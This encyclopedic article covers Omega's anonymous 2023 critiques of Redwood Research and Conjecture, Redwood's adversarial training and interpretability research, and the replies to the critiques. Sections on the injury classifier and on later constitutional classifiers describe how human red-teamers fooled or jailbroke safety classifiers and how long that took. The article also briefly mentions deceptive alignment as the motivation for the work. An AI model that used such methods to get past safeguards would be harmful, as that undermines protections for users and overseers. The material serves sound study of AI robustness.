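# Anonymous 2023 critiques of Redwood Research and Conjecture, and the organizations' replies

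## The two organizations, the anonymous authors and the order of events

In 2023 an anonymous group writing as Omega published long critiques of two AI safety organizations, the American non-profit Redwood Research and the London start-up Conjecture. Both did technical AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Omega argued that each had produced too little good research for the money it had received. It also criticized how Redwood's managers treated staff and questioned the honesty of Conjecture's chief executive. Redwood's chief executive publicly conceded some points and disputed others. Conjecture's leaders called the critique of their company a hit piece and declined to answer it line by line.

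The critics, the two organizations and most of the commenters were part of or close to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and both organizations hired heavily from the movement. Redwood's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving, according to Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*. Redwood and Conjecture researchers published most of their work on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on aligning AI with human intentions. Omega published on the EA Forum, the movement's own discussion site, and put copies on LessWrong, a related site.

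The critiques came a few months after effective altruism's worst scandal, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Prosecutors soon charged its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of the movement's largest donors, with fraud. His foundation had awarded Redwood a grant that Redwood never received, and he was among Conjecture's investors. Many in the movement concluded that they had trusted prominent people too readily and had kept their doubts private. In June 2023 Omega wrote that the past year had shown how much strong governance matters. A reader whom Omega addressed as Oli, commenting on *Omega's Shortform*, a thread of Omega's notes, wanted more people to "poke at" organizations, "especially post-FTX", despite disagreeing strongly with both critiques.

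### Redwood and Conjecture

Redwood started in Berkeley, California, in 2021. Nate Thomas, a physicist by training, was its chief executive in 2023. His co-founder Buck Shlegeris, the chief technology officer, had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety group. In October 2021, Redwood described itself on the EA Forum as doing applied alignment research, meaning experiments on existing models from which researchers might learn something about controlling more capable ones. Its first large project used adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. The team wanted a language model that would never continue a story with someone getting hurt. It later moved to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

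In its post on Redwood, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), Omega counted ten researchers, down from a peak of fifteen. Redwood was influential for its size. It ran two rounds of a machine learning bootcamp for people entering the field, and it managed Constellation, a shared office of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley where staff of Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and several EA organizations worked. Omega described Redwood as partly a gatekeeper to the movement's central institutions, and gave that as one reason its conduct mattered beyond its own staff.

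Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021. Leahy and Black had helped start EleutherAI, a research collective that built large language models and released them openly. Alfour had run a software firm that worked on a cryptocurrency. In its launch post, Conjecture said it aimed to scale up alignment research. It defended its choice to be a for-profit company, arguing that this would let the founders raise investment quickly while staying free to expand the research.

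In the post on Conjecture, also titled *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), Omega reports that the organization grew from four employees to at least 22, and estimates that a third of them worked on products, including Verbalize, a transcription tool. Its research began with interpretability and conceptual work on what language models are. In November 2022 it turned to cognitive emulation, a plan to build bounded AI systems that reason in human-like steps people can check. Conjecture kept some of its work secret under an infohazard policy, which set rules against publishing results that might speed up dangerous AI.

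The difference in legal form shaped both critiques. Omega asked whether donations to Redwood would have done more good elsewhere, and whether investors who wanted a profit would pull Conjecture away from safety.

### Who Omega was and whom it chose

Omega was a shared account whose authors changed between the posts. Omega said the Redwood critique was by two technical AI safety researchers, one senior (more than four years' experience) and one junior, and others who had spent significant time in the Bay Area community. It said the Conjecture critique was by one technical researcher with more than four years' experience and one non-technical person with experience in the EA community.

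Those descriptions suggest that the Redwood text received more technical checking than it did. In a comment after publication, the main writer for Omega said that they had no background in technical AI safety and had not checked some of the other contributors' material as thoroughly as they should have. They also saw an advantage in being an outsider, because it had led them to press the specialists for more specific criticisms. The lapse matters little for the technical charges, since readers can examine the research themselves, but it matters more for charges based on private conversations, where readers depend on the authors' care.

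The authors said that signing their names would be professionally unwise, and Omega mentioned protection against retaliation in a comment. They also warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. One critic replied in *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* that people should know who is accusing them.

Omega explained why it was writing only after readers of the second post pointed out that it had not. It said that newcomers to AI safety tend to apply to the organizations they have heard of, because criticism of those organizations circulates in conversations that junior people never hear. It focused on faults because organizations already advertise their merits. It also said that it would not scrutinize an individual or a small organization this closely.

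Hence the selection rule. The series page, *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, limits the series to organizations that have received more than $10 million per year. MIRI and OpenAI were left aside because others had already written about them. Omega's own figures fit the rule poorly:

| | Redwood | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Funding known to Omega | just over $21 million since 2021 | roughly $10 million, in 2022 |
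| Yearly average over the organization's life | about $10 million | under $7 million |
| Yearly average without the Constellation office | about $7 million | not applicable |

Redwood reaches the threshold only if the money for Constellation counts, which paid for office space used largely by other organizations. Conjecture raised about $10 million in a single year, which is at the threshold, not above it, and Omega knew of no later round. A footnote to the Conjecture post, in the copy of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* that shows its edits, puts the two organizations' funding at similar levels. Their yearly averages are similar if Constellation is left out, but both averages are below the threshold. The rule seems to have been closer to "has raised about $10 million or more", and Omega uses that looser form in its later introduction to the series when arguing that a sum of this size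 should have produced results. The rule therefore does not establish that Omega picked its targets mechanically, though this does not make any particular charge false.

### The posts, the replies and the edits

Omega sent Redwood a draft before publication and thanked it for feedback and corrections. The critique appeared on the EA Forum on 31 March 2023, after at least fifty hours of collective work. A summary on LessWrong, *Critiques of Redwood Research*, divided it into four areas, and Omega posted the full text there some weeks later. The charges were:

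- Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers, which contributed to an avoidable failure in adversarial training and to disruptive changes of direction.
- It left much of its research unpublished and wrote the rest mainly for readers inside the movement.
- Its output was underwhelming for the money and staff time spent.
- Its managers tolerated burnout and dismissed people abruptly, and neither Redwood nor Constellation did enough to include women and minorities.

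Omega also suggested that close personal ties between Redwood and Open Philanthropy might help to explain the size of the grants.

Thomas said in the comments that Redwood's most important error was growing too fast, and denied that his team had not known the existing research on adversarial training. Omega logged edits on 31 March, 1 April and 4 April. Most fixed links or clarified wording, including the account of Redwood's funding. In one edit, Omega withdrew a complaint about behaviour at Constellation because its contributor explained that the incident had happened elsewhere.

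Readers of the first post raised points that Omega had considered but not made clear, so Omega decided to state its bottom-line recommendations explicitly in future posts and to show drafts to five to ten specialists, including some likely to disagree. For the second post, on Conjecture, it consulted a small group of experienced alignment researchers and Conjecture itself. Conjecture's leaders replied with a letter asking for a rewrite, and Omega printed the letter in full in an appendix.

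The Conjecture critique went up on 12 June 2023. The LessWrong copy is timed at 1:32 UTC, when it was still the evening of 11 June in California. Its charges were:

- Conjecture's research was of low quality, with unclear assumptions and selective evidence.
- Leahy and the company had misrepresented themselves to funders and officials. Leahy had also helped to speed up the race to build powerful AI, overstated a student project and reversed his position on releasing language models.
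- The company had hired too quickly, before it had promising results.
- It had no clear plan for reconciling profit with safety.
- It reacted defensively to criticism and engaged too little with outside researchers.

Omega advised people against working at Conjecture, opposed further funding until the company dealt with these concerns, and asked the community to consider how far it wanted to lend the company legitimacy. Omega later wrote that the reception was "a lot more critical" than it had expected, and thought its bluntly stated recommendations were what had struck people as so strong. The reviewers, who shared background knowledge with the authors that most commenters lacked, had not predicted this reaction.

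Between 14 and 16 June Omega revised the text, softening its advice about working at Conjecture but judging the research more harshly. The original advice, "We would advise against working at Conjecture", became a general preference for most other AI safety organizations, with a description of the few people whom Conjecture might suit. Omega had first written that Conjecture's posts taken together would "at best" reach the standard of a workshop paper, the less demanding kind of publication at machine learning conferences, but the revised version put them below that standard. Omega's changelog describes this edit only as a clarification. The LessWrong copy keeps the original wording on both points, so quotations from the critique can differ depending on which site they come from.

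On 18 July 2023 Omega published a separate introduction to the series. It explained the purpose and the criteria, gave the most weight to research output, and answered the objection that Conjecture was pursuing hits-based research, a strategy that accepts many failures for a chance at a rare large success. On the EA Forum, the authors' description of themselves now appears in the introduction and no longer at the top of the two critiques.

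In the Redwood post, Omega announced a follow-up on Constellation and Open Philanthropy, and told a member of Redwood's staff that Redwood would see a draft. Omega also promised a critique of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, straight after the one on Conjecture. Neither post appeared under Omega's name. In July 2026 Omega's LessWrong page showed only the introduction and the two critiques.

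The series ended without an announcement. Omega spoke of "taking a short break", and a reader later wrote that they were sorry it had not continued. The most likely explanation is a lack of people to do the work. The non-technical author had ideas for further posts but needed a specialist to develop them, the technical co-author had little time, and few people wanted unpaid, anonymous work that was likely to draw hostility. The non-technical author also admitted taking the reaction to the Conjecture post hard.

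The missing post on Constellation and Open Philanthropy leaves the larger gap. Commenters asked whether Open Philanthropy should have funded Redwood at all, and on what grounds it chose among research agendas. Omega answered briefly and deferred the rest to that post.

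## Whether the failure of Redwood's adversarial training project was foreseeable

Omega's most concrete technical criticism was that Redwood should have foreseen the failure of its first large project, an attempt to build a story-writing system that would never describe someone getting hurt. Nobody disputes that the system missed this goal, but there is disagreement over whether earlier research made the failure predictable and, if so, whether that was a reason not to try.

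### How the system worked

The idea for the project came from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sat on Redwood's board. Ordinary training improves a model's average performance, but a powerful AI system might be in a position where a single failure would be catastrophic, and a rare enough failure may never come up during training. Adversarial training is a way to search for such failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried it with an easily recognized stand-in for catastrophe, an injury in a piece of fan fiction. Their system received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no one was injured. They counted anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut as an injury, including illness and death.

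The continuations came from a version of GPT-Neo, an open language model that Connor Leahy and Sid Black, later of Conjecture, had helped to build. A much smaller model, the classifier, estimated how likely each continuation was to contain an injury. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the system discarded the continuation and tried again, up to 100 times. Redwood applied adversarial training only to the classifier.

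The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages, a tenth of which contained injuries. It then attacked the classifier in three rounds, retraining it after each one. In the first round, contractors wrote passages by hand that described an injury but scored below 5%. Next, the team had GPT-3 paraphrase those passages and kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. For the last round, Redwood built an editing tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. Contractors produced about 4,900 training examples this way.

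For the finished system, Redwood set a far stricter threshold and rejected any continuation that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. This also rejected roughly a quarter of harmless continuations, but it barely reduced the quality of the stories. Raters preferred the filtered continuation 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Without any filter, about 2.4% of continuations contained an injury. With the filter, Ziegler and colleagues measured the following:

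| | Classifier before adversarial training | Classifier after all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a test set of 100,033 passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated share of filtered continuations with an injury | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | 0 to 0.0070% | 0 to 0.0056% |
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
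| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The filter cut the injury rate about 800-fold, but the original classifier had already achieved this through ordinary training and a strict threshold. Adversarial training did not measurably change how often the system failed on ordinary stories, but it roughly doubled the time a person needed to deliberately make the classifier fail.

### Why rare failures were easy to find

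Before adversarial training, Redwood's classifier looked much safer on ordinary prompts than it did when someone searched for failures. On ordinary prompts, about 3 in 100,000 of the system's continuations contained an injury, so a reader would have to go through about 33,000 to find one. Redwood put the cost of labelling 30,000 at about $10,000. A contractor with the editing tool found a failure every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8 each. That comes to about 37 failures in an eight-hour day, and the reader would have to go through some 1.2 million continuations to find as many. Against the final classifier, the contractor would still find about 18 a day.

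The two figures differ so much because the average weights each passage by how often it turns up, while an attacker can pick passages that almost never do. The contractor starts with a passage that the classifier rightly rejects, swaps one word for the replacement that lowers the score most, checks that someone still gets hurt, and repeats this until the score drops below the threshold. The resulting text may be unlike anything in the training data. After the paper came out, Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, used the tool this way and produced a passage in about 40 minutes. In it, a couple talk quietly in a garden until the man's "eyes exploded, and he died instantly", as he snapped out a list of patrol vehicles and personal watercraft. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. A model trained on fan fiction would practically never write that sentence, so it adds almost nothing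 to the average failure rate.

The comparison with random reading makes the tool look more powerful than it was. A commenter on Redwood's first report objected that contractors would also find failures quickly without it. Redwood then tested this and found that contractors took 20 minutes to find a failure without the tool and 13 with it. Most of the advantage over random reading therefore comes from searching deliberately. Contractors could also rewrite the continuation as well as the prompt, so some of the failures they found were sentences that the writing model was unlikely ever to produce. Redwood allowed this because it expected that a deceptive AI system might behave very differently in rare situations that nobody could list in advance, and it wanted a classifier that would stay reliable in strange conditions. The times in the table therefore measure the classifier's weakness under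 attack and are little guide to the danger to somebody who just wants a story.

### Redwood's changing account

Redwood first reported the results earlier in 2022, in an upbeat blog post that presented the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. One reader asked whether the project had worked, since he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person could not find a failure, and Redwood had achieved a doubling. A member of the team answered that they had made real progress on defence but had hoped for more, and that the attack tools had improved faster than the classifier.

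In September 2022 the team revised its verdict in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, by dmz (2022), the username of Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author. The project had originally aimed for a system that never produced an injury, as far as the team could tell. Ziegler wrote that Redwood "fell well short of that target" and that the tone of the first report had been too positive. Redwood added a note to that report saying so. In a LessWrong review of the September post more than a year later, Oliver Habryka called the project reasonable to attempt and praised Redwood for admitting that it had overstated its results.

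The September post also declined to call the project a proper negative result, because poor choices in the training process could explain the outcome. dmz gives several:

- Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical one, a character's remark only hints that her companion had slit someone's throat the day before. The classifier never trained on anything as blatant as Thomas's exploding eyes.
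- The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the editing tool. Many contractors found a simple trick and repeated it. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had largely learned to recognize the marks of these particular attacks.
- The classifier was too small to learn much from some 6,000 adversarial examples. At a threshold of 50% it judged more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages in a validation set to be harmless, although most passages of this kind contained an injury.

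A different attack plan would have fixed the first two, and neither depends on knowing that other people's defences had failed. Omega's charge was specifically about that knowledge.

### Omega's charge and the replies

Omega called the failure "wholly unsurprising", given almost a decade of similar attempts by hundreds or even thousands of researchers. Its main evidence was RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by how often they answer correctly when an attacker can change every pixel slightly, too little for a person to notice much. Omega reported that the best model scored below 50% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Redwood's problem was harder still, because its attackers could write any text they liked. Omega knew of almost no progress against such unrestricted attacks on images, and it doubted that text would be easier. It concluded that a more thorough literature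 review and conversations with specialists could have saved considerable time and money, and it linked the mistake to Redwood's shortage of senior researchers.

The benchmark does show that the problem is hard to solve, despite steady progress. In its table for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, an ordinary model classifies about 95% of images correctly, but none once an attacker has altered them. The best score under attack was about 44% for a paper published in 2018 and 66% for one from October 2020. The highest so far is about 74%, from a 2024 paper.

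The ImageNet figure from RobustBench is only an indirect guide to Redwood's chances. A model on RobustBench has to name the right category for every image, while Redwood's classifier had to avoid only one kind of mistake and could reject a quarter of harmless continuations without spoiling the stories. An image classifier would also do better if it could decline to answer whenever it was slightly unsure. But Redwood's attackers had more freedom than the benchmark allows. Because of both differences, the ImageNet figure alone is not enough to judge how likely the project was to succeed.

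Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who commented on the critique, thought that Omega had picked the wrong comparison. He pointed instead to work in which people write examples to fool a text model and researchers then train on them. Meta had published a dataset of this kind, Adversarial NLI, before Redwood started. Hendrycks guessed that about a hundred papers had used the approach, but he still considered it underexplored and was glad that Redwood had tried it. Thomas agreed with the comparison. He added that he had fooled a Meta sentiment model by hand in about ten minutes, but had needed Redwood's tools to beat Redwood's classifier. That was one person's informal test on two different tasks, so it is weak evidence that Redwood's classifier was unusually robust. Hendrycks's comparison is still closer than Omega's, and someone using it would have expected what happened, a moderate gain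 in robustness that fell far short of a guarantee.

Thomas also disputed the claim that the team was ignorant of the field. He wrote that at the start of the project the team had reviewed the literature, including the papers Omega linked to, and had discussed the proposal with relevant experts. He accepted that Redwood had made important mistakes but not that it had "failed to understand the state of the field". The paper is consistent with this account. Ziegler and colleagues cite the main work on image attacks and explain that they chose unrestricted attacks because they wanted to avoid every feasible failure. But they wrote it at the end of the project, so it cannot show what the team knew in 2021.

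The fullest reply came from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley who had advised Redwood. He argued that one could tell an equally convincing story about any ambitious project after it had failed. People had advised him against many of his own most successful projects, and could have said they saw it coming if those had failed. He thought Redwood had chosen a problem of about the right difficulty but had gone wrong in carrying it out. It took on two ambitious goals at once, defending against unrestricted attacks and doing so for a type of failure that only human judgement can define. Redwood cared mainly about the first and had added the second somewhat arbitrarily. Steinhardt thought it should have started with the simplest possible case.

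Steinhardt nevertheless conceded part of Omega's point. After the paper, Redwood moved to simpler tasks with unrestricted attacks, then dropped them after several months of less progress than it wanted. He thought it should have been able to make that decision after one or two months. Some of the delay came from unfamiliarity with the literature, and at one point the team spent a few weeks stuck on a standard, known problem. This happened during the follow-up work, so it does not directly contradict Thomas's statement about the start of the original project. But it suggests that the team had read the relevant papers without gaining the working knowledge that lets a specialist recognize a familiar problem in a new form.

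Another commenter defended the project on the grounds that, as he understood it, Redwood wanted to eliminate only the mistakes that the model was competent to avoid. If a story says that a man's "mitochondria were liberated", a reader needs some biology to see that he is in trouble, and a model that lacks this knowledge has not failed in the way that matters for alignment. This narrower kind of robustness may be achievable even if perfect robustness is not. The commenter admitted that the distinction had not been very clear in practice, and dmz went further, saying that under Redwood's definition of the task, the classifier could easily fail by accident, just by not understanding a scene. Ziegler proposed that future projects count only vividly described injuries and train the writing model itself, so that only a model skilled enough to describe an injury could fail. The argument gives some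 reason to think the general plan could have worked, but it is a weaker defence of the experiment, which did not test this narrower kind of robustness.

Thomas's garden passage caused a similar confusion. Quintin Pope, a commenter on the September post, showed that GPT-3 recognized the injury when he asked it to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that he had built the passage to fool one classifier, so it was no surprise that a different model got it right. The relevant test was how hard it would be to find a new failure by attacking GPT-3 with the same tools.

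The hindsight argument is a good answer to the claim that Redwood should never have tried. A project that will probably fail can still be worth starting if success would be valuable enough and failure would waste few resources. The argument is a weaker answer to the claim that failure was likely, because Omega's evidence did not depend on knowing the outcome. Attacks had been beating defences for years before 2021, and both Omega's comparison and Hendrycks's suggested that a system with no failures was unlikely. Redwood could have known this. It could also have controlled how many resources it used to find out, and on that point Steinhardt's criticism is more useful than Omega's original one.

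Omega largely accepted this view. It told Steinhardt that it could see why he had read its post as criticizing the choice of problem, which it had not intended, and it revised the text to say that problem selection was not its main concern. The new version argues that with more background research the team might have found a novel approach, and that it could have saved effort by recognizing sooner that its methods were unlikely to work, a point Omega credited to Steinhardt. In the comments, Omega also accepted that too much reading beforehand can lead researchers to dismiss ideas worth trying. But it kept the phrase "wholly unsurprising" and the statement that it would expect such a project to fail without a major new insight. That is hard to reconcile with the revision, because if a new insight was necessary, starting without one was a poor choice of project as well as poor execution.

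### Shlegeris's later verdict and the classifiers of 2025 and 2026

Buck Shlegeris, who co-founded Redwood, has since been harder on the project than its other defenders were in 2023. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt recorded around mid-2025, he said that the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly" and had had little influence. At first everyone at Redwood, perhaps six people, worked on it, and then a growing technical staff did for the first six months, before the team shrank to four. In late 2021 Redwood thought the project was going well enough to split the organization between adversarial training and interpretability, a judgement that Shlegeris now considers perhaps a little premature.

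His explanation has little to do with the literature. He thinks Redwood should have assumed it would be bad at its first machine learning paper and picked a project so short that this would not matter, ideally one that produced something tangible in a month. He also thinks it should have published sooner and set a lower bar for success. This is close to Steinhardt's criticism and Omega's revised one, since all three are essentially complaints that Redwood took too long to learn that its approach was not working.

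Shlegeris also explained the tone of the first report. Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff and wanted to become the obvious place for AI safety researchers to work. He felt that Anthropic was pitching itself dishonestly to recruits, and that he had to compete on those terms by projecting strength and competence. He called this a mistake and said he regrets it. Of the people who objected to the report, he found Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, the most helpful.

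By the time of the podcast, a similar project had succeeded. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of classifiers meant to block jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful information despite its safeguards. One classifier checks the user's questions and the other checks the model's answers. Their developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and have language models generate large amounts of training data from it. Shlegeris considered Redwood's paper very similar in some ways, except that Redwood had used "a dumb and fake definition of failure" and had not been thinking of language models as systems that answer questions. Greenblatt thought that Redwood could perhaps have produced a version of the Anthropic work in 2022 or 2023. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, who worked on the Anthropic classifiers, whether Redwood's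 paper had helped, and Perez told him that it had not had much influence.

So Redwood can claim some foresight but not much credit. The similarity still counts against the most pessimistic reading of Omega's charge, that a decade of failed defences showed this kind of work was hopeless. Classifiers hardened through repeated human attacks proved useful once researchers applied them to a real harm and stopped aiming for a system that never fails.

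Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Anthropic's newer versions by paying people to attack them with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Against a system like the 2025 one, attackers found four methods that drew out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on all eight target questions. Each method took 27 hours to find on average. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, no one found a method that drew out answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. That version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while Redwood's filter had rejected a quarter of harmless continuations.

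These hours are not directly comparable with Redwood's 26 minutes, because Anthropic's attackers had to find one method that worked across many questions, while a Redwood contractor needed only a single bad sentence. Redwood's contractors could also watch the classifier's score change as they edited, and Shlegeris pointed out that nobody gives real attackers such tools. Redwood's harsher test therefore explains some of the gap. Cunningham and colleagues themselves write that "no defenses are perfectly robust", and experts working outside the paid programme completely broke an intermediate version with substantial effort and automated tools.

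Government tests of several companies' systems had similar results. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its testers needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

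The gains are also narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker described a model that took about five hours to break on a small set of requests about biological misuse, but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The speaker attributed the improvement to effort and investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. Redwood's team had expected larger models to help substantially. On this evidence, a larger classifier alone would probably not have made the project succeed.

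## The quality and publication of Redwood's interpretability research

Omega thought better of Redwood's interpretability research than of its adversarial training, but still found Redwood's overall output disappointing given the money and staff time spent on it. The argument centred on two works from late 2022. Omega's favourite was a paper that traced how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence, while Redwood's was causal scrubbing, a method for testing whether such an explanation is true.

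### How a small model picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes certain sentences. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". A simple way to get the answer is to list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and give the one that remains. The team wanted to find out whether the model does something like this, and which of its parts are responsible.

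GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. The team looked for the important ones with a technique it called path patching. The team ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with the output that head produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, the head mattered. The team began with the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backwards to the heads that feed them.

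It found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. Three classes carry out the main steps:

1. Duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has already occurred, and record where.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

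When the team switched off all the name mover heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their job. Two more heads consistently pushed against the right answer, and the team guessed that they might make the model's mistakes less severe.

On average, the model scored the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. To test the explanation, the team measured how this lead changed when it switched off heads by replacing their output with an average over sentences with three unrelated names. It ran the same tests on a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the two that push the wrong way:

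| Test | Gap for the 26-head circuit | Gap for the simpler circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off every head outside the circuit and compare the lead with the whole model's | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Remove the same heads from circuit and model, chosen at random or by class, and compare | Small | Large |
| Search for the heads whose removal makes circuit and model differ most | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

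The simpler circuit came closer to the whole model on the first test, even though it left out heads that the model can use. Matching the model's performance is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is complete. The last test exposed a serious gap in the full circuit too. Removing certain heads affected the circuit and the model very differently, with a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. These heads came from several classes, and the team left the explanation for later work.

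The explanation did lead to a successful prediction, that repeating "Mary" would confuse a model that relies on spotting repeated names. When the team added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also did not analyse the MLP layers, the model's other main components, although switching off all but the first of these made the model unable to do the task.

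### How causal scrubbing works

The tests in the table measure which heads the model needs, but they do not check the description of what each head does, so the team had to design separate experiments for that. According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the forum post that introduced the method, researchers in the field normally relied on ad hoc checks like these, and anyone judging a result had to understand both the model's behaviour and the proposed explanation in depth. Redwood wanted something closer to the automatic tests that programmers run on their code. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes an algorithm that scores a hypothesis about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it.

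One of Redwood's two test cases was induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a passage mentions Ada Lovelace and the name "Ada" later comes up again, a language model will tend to predict "Lovelace". The method would test the usual explanation as follows:

1. State the hypothesis. An early head marks "Lovelace" as a word that follows "Ada". At the second "Ada", a later head looks for a word with that mark and copies it.
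2. Work out which activations, the numbers passed between the model's parts, should be interchangeable. If the early head records only the preceding word, its output at "Lovelace" should work just as well when it comes from another text where the preceding word is also "Ada". Activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can come from any text at all.
3. Make all of these swaps at once and run the model.
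4. Measure how much performance survives.

Redwood expressed the result as the percentage of loss recovered, where loss measures how badly the model predicts:

recovered = (baseline loss − loss after the swaps) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

The baseline is a version of the model's predictions without the information in question. For example, if the original loss were 3, the baseline loss 5 and the loss after the swaps 3.5, the hypothesis would recover 1.5 of the 2-point gap between original and baseline, or 75%. A true and complete hypothesis should recover about 100%, because the swaps change only things that make no difference.

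The simple explanation of induction did poorly, and Redwood used the method to work out a more complicated one. Shlegeris later wrote in a LessWrong review of the method that induction heads were "not the simple circuit which many people claimed". Redwood also tested the method on a small model trained to tell whether a string of parentheses balances.

A low score is more informative than a high one. The hypothesis that every detail of the model matters allows no swaps, so it gets a full score without explaining anything. A high score therefore means little unless the hypothesis is specific. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that the method is not guaranteed to reject false or incomplete hypotheses. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* compares it with two similar tests and finds that each of the three accepts some hypotheses that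 another rejects.

### Omega's comparison and the replies

Redwood's website listed six research projects. Three were adversarial training and the two works above. The others were about how networks represent several features in one neuron, how language models compare with people at predicting the next word, and what one-layer models can compute. Only two of the six had led to papers at major machine learning conferences, the adversarial training paper at NeurIPS in 2022 and *Interpretability in the Wild* at ICLR in 2023.

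Omega was impressed by the second of these, but considered it no better than two papers by people with far smaller budgets. One was about grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. Neel Nanda and his co-authors trained a small network to do addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. They found that it represented numbers as rotations around a circle, and that this mechanism formed gradually, well before the sudden improvement. Omega credited the work mainly to two independent researchers. The other paper, by two PhD students and their advisers, looked for a language model's knowledge in its activations rather than its output. Their method searched for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and needed no examples labelled true or false.

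Thomas replied that Omega had picked the wrong work. He considered causal scrubbing Redwood's most significant output and "substantially more important" than *Interpretability in the Wild*. Omega had reported this view in a footnote. Omega agreed that causal scrubbing was much more novel and addressed an important problem, but was unsure whether the method would provide a workable solution.

Nanda said he was flattered but called the comparison "poor and somewhat unfair". He thought causal scrubbing was about as good as *Interpretability in the Wild* and had already influenced other AI safety groups. The paper that Omega praised had not been a priority for Redwood, as far as he knew, and was mainly the work of three junior staff advised by Jacob Steinhardt. He thought most academic interpretability research was not very good at dealing with large language models, and named three professors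 as exceptions. He considered Redwood already among the five best interpretability groups in the world by his own "pretty low bar", though he agreed it could produce much more.

Omega admitted cherry-picking its two examples from the best academic and independent research. This weakens the comparison as a criticism of quality, since a young organization whose best paper matches the best in its field is doing well. Steinhardt co-authored all three papers, so the comparison also does not show that Redwood's paper lacked senior guidance that the others had, though Nanda said Steinhardt joined the grokking project only after the core research was done. The comparison supports Omega's complaint only when combined with Redwood's much larger budget.

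Nanda's point about the junior staff suggests that Redwood could get good work from inexperienced people, but also that its most admired paper used only a small part of its resources. If so, the case for the rest of the spending depended heavily on causal scrubbing, whose value was hard to judge in early 2023, a few months after its release.

### Whether Redwood should have written more papers

Omega also criticized Redwood for publishing many of its results only on the Alignment Forum, which few machine learning researchers outside the safety community read or cite. Omega understood that Redwood had never published a significant fraction of its research. In comments on *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Omega singled out causal scrubbing, Redwood's flagship project, which at the time existed only as forum posts. Omega recommended that Redwood write up such work in the standard academic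 format, release it as a preprint and submit it to conferences more often.

Omega's main argument was that the wider field is far larger and has expertise that the safety community lacks. Publishing papers would bring Redwood better criticism, help it recruit experienced researchers, and let others build on its results. It would also help funders without personal ties to Redwood judge its work. Omega thought the usual safety argument for secrecy, that publishing might speed up dangerous AI, did not apply to Redwood's research.

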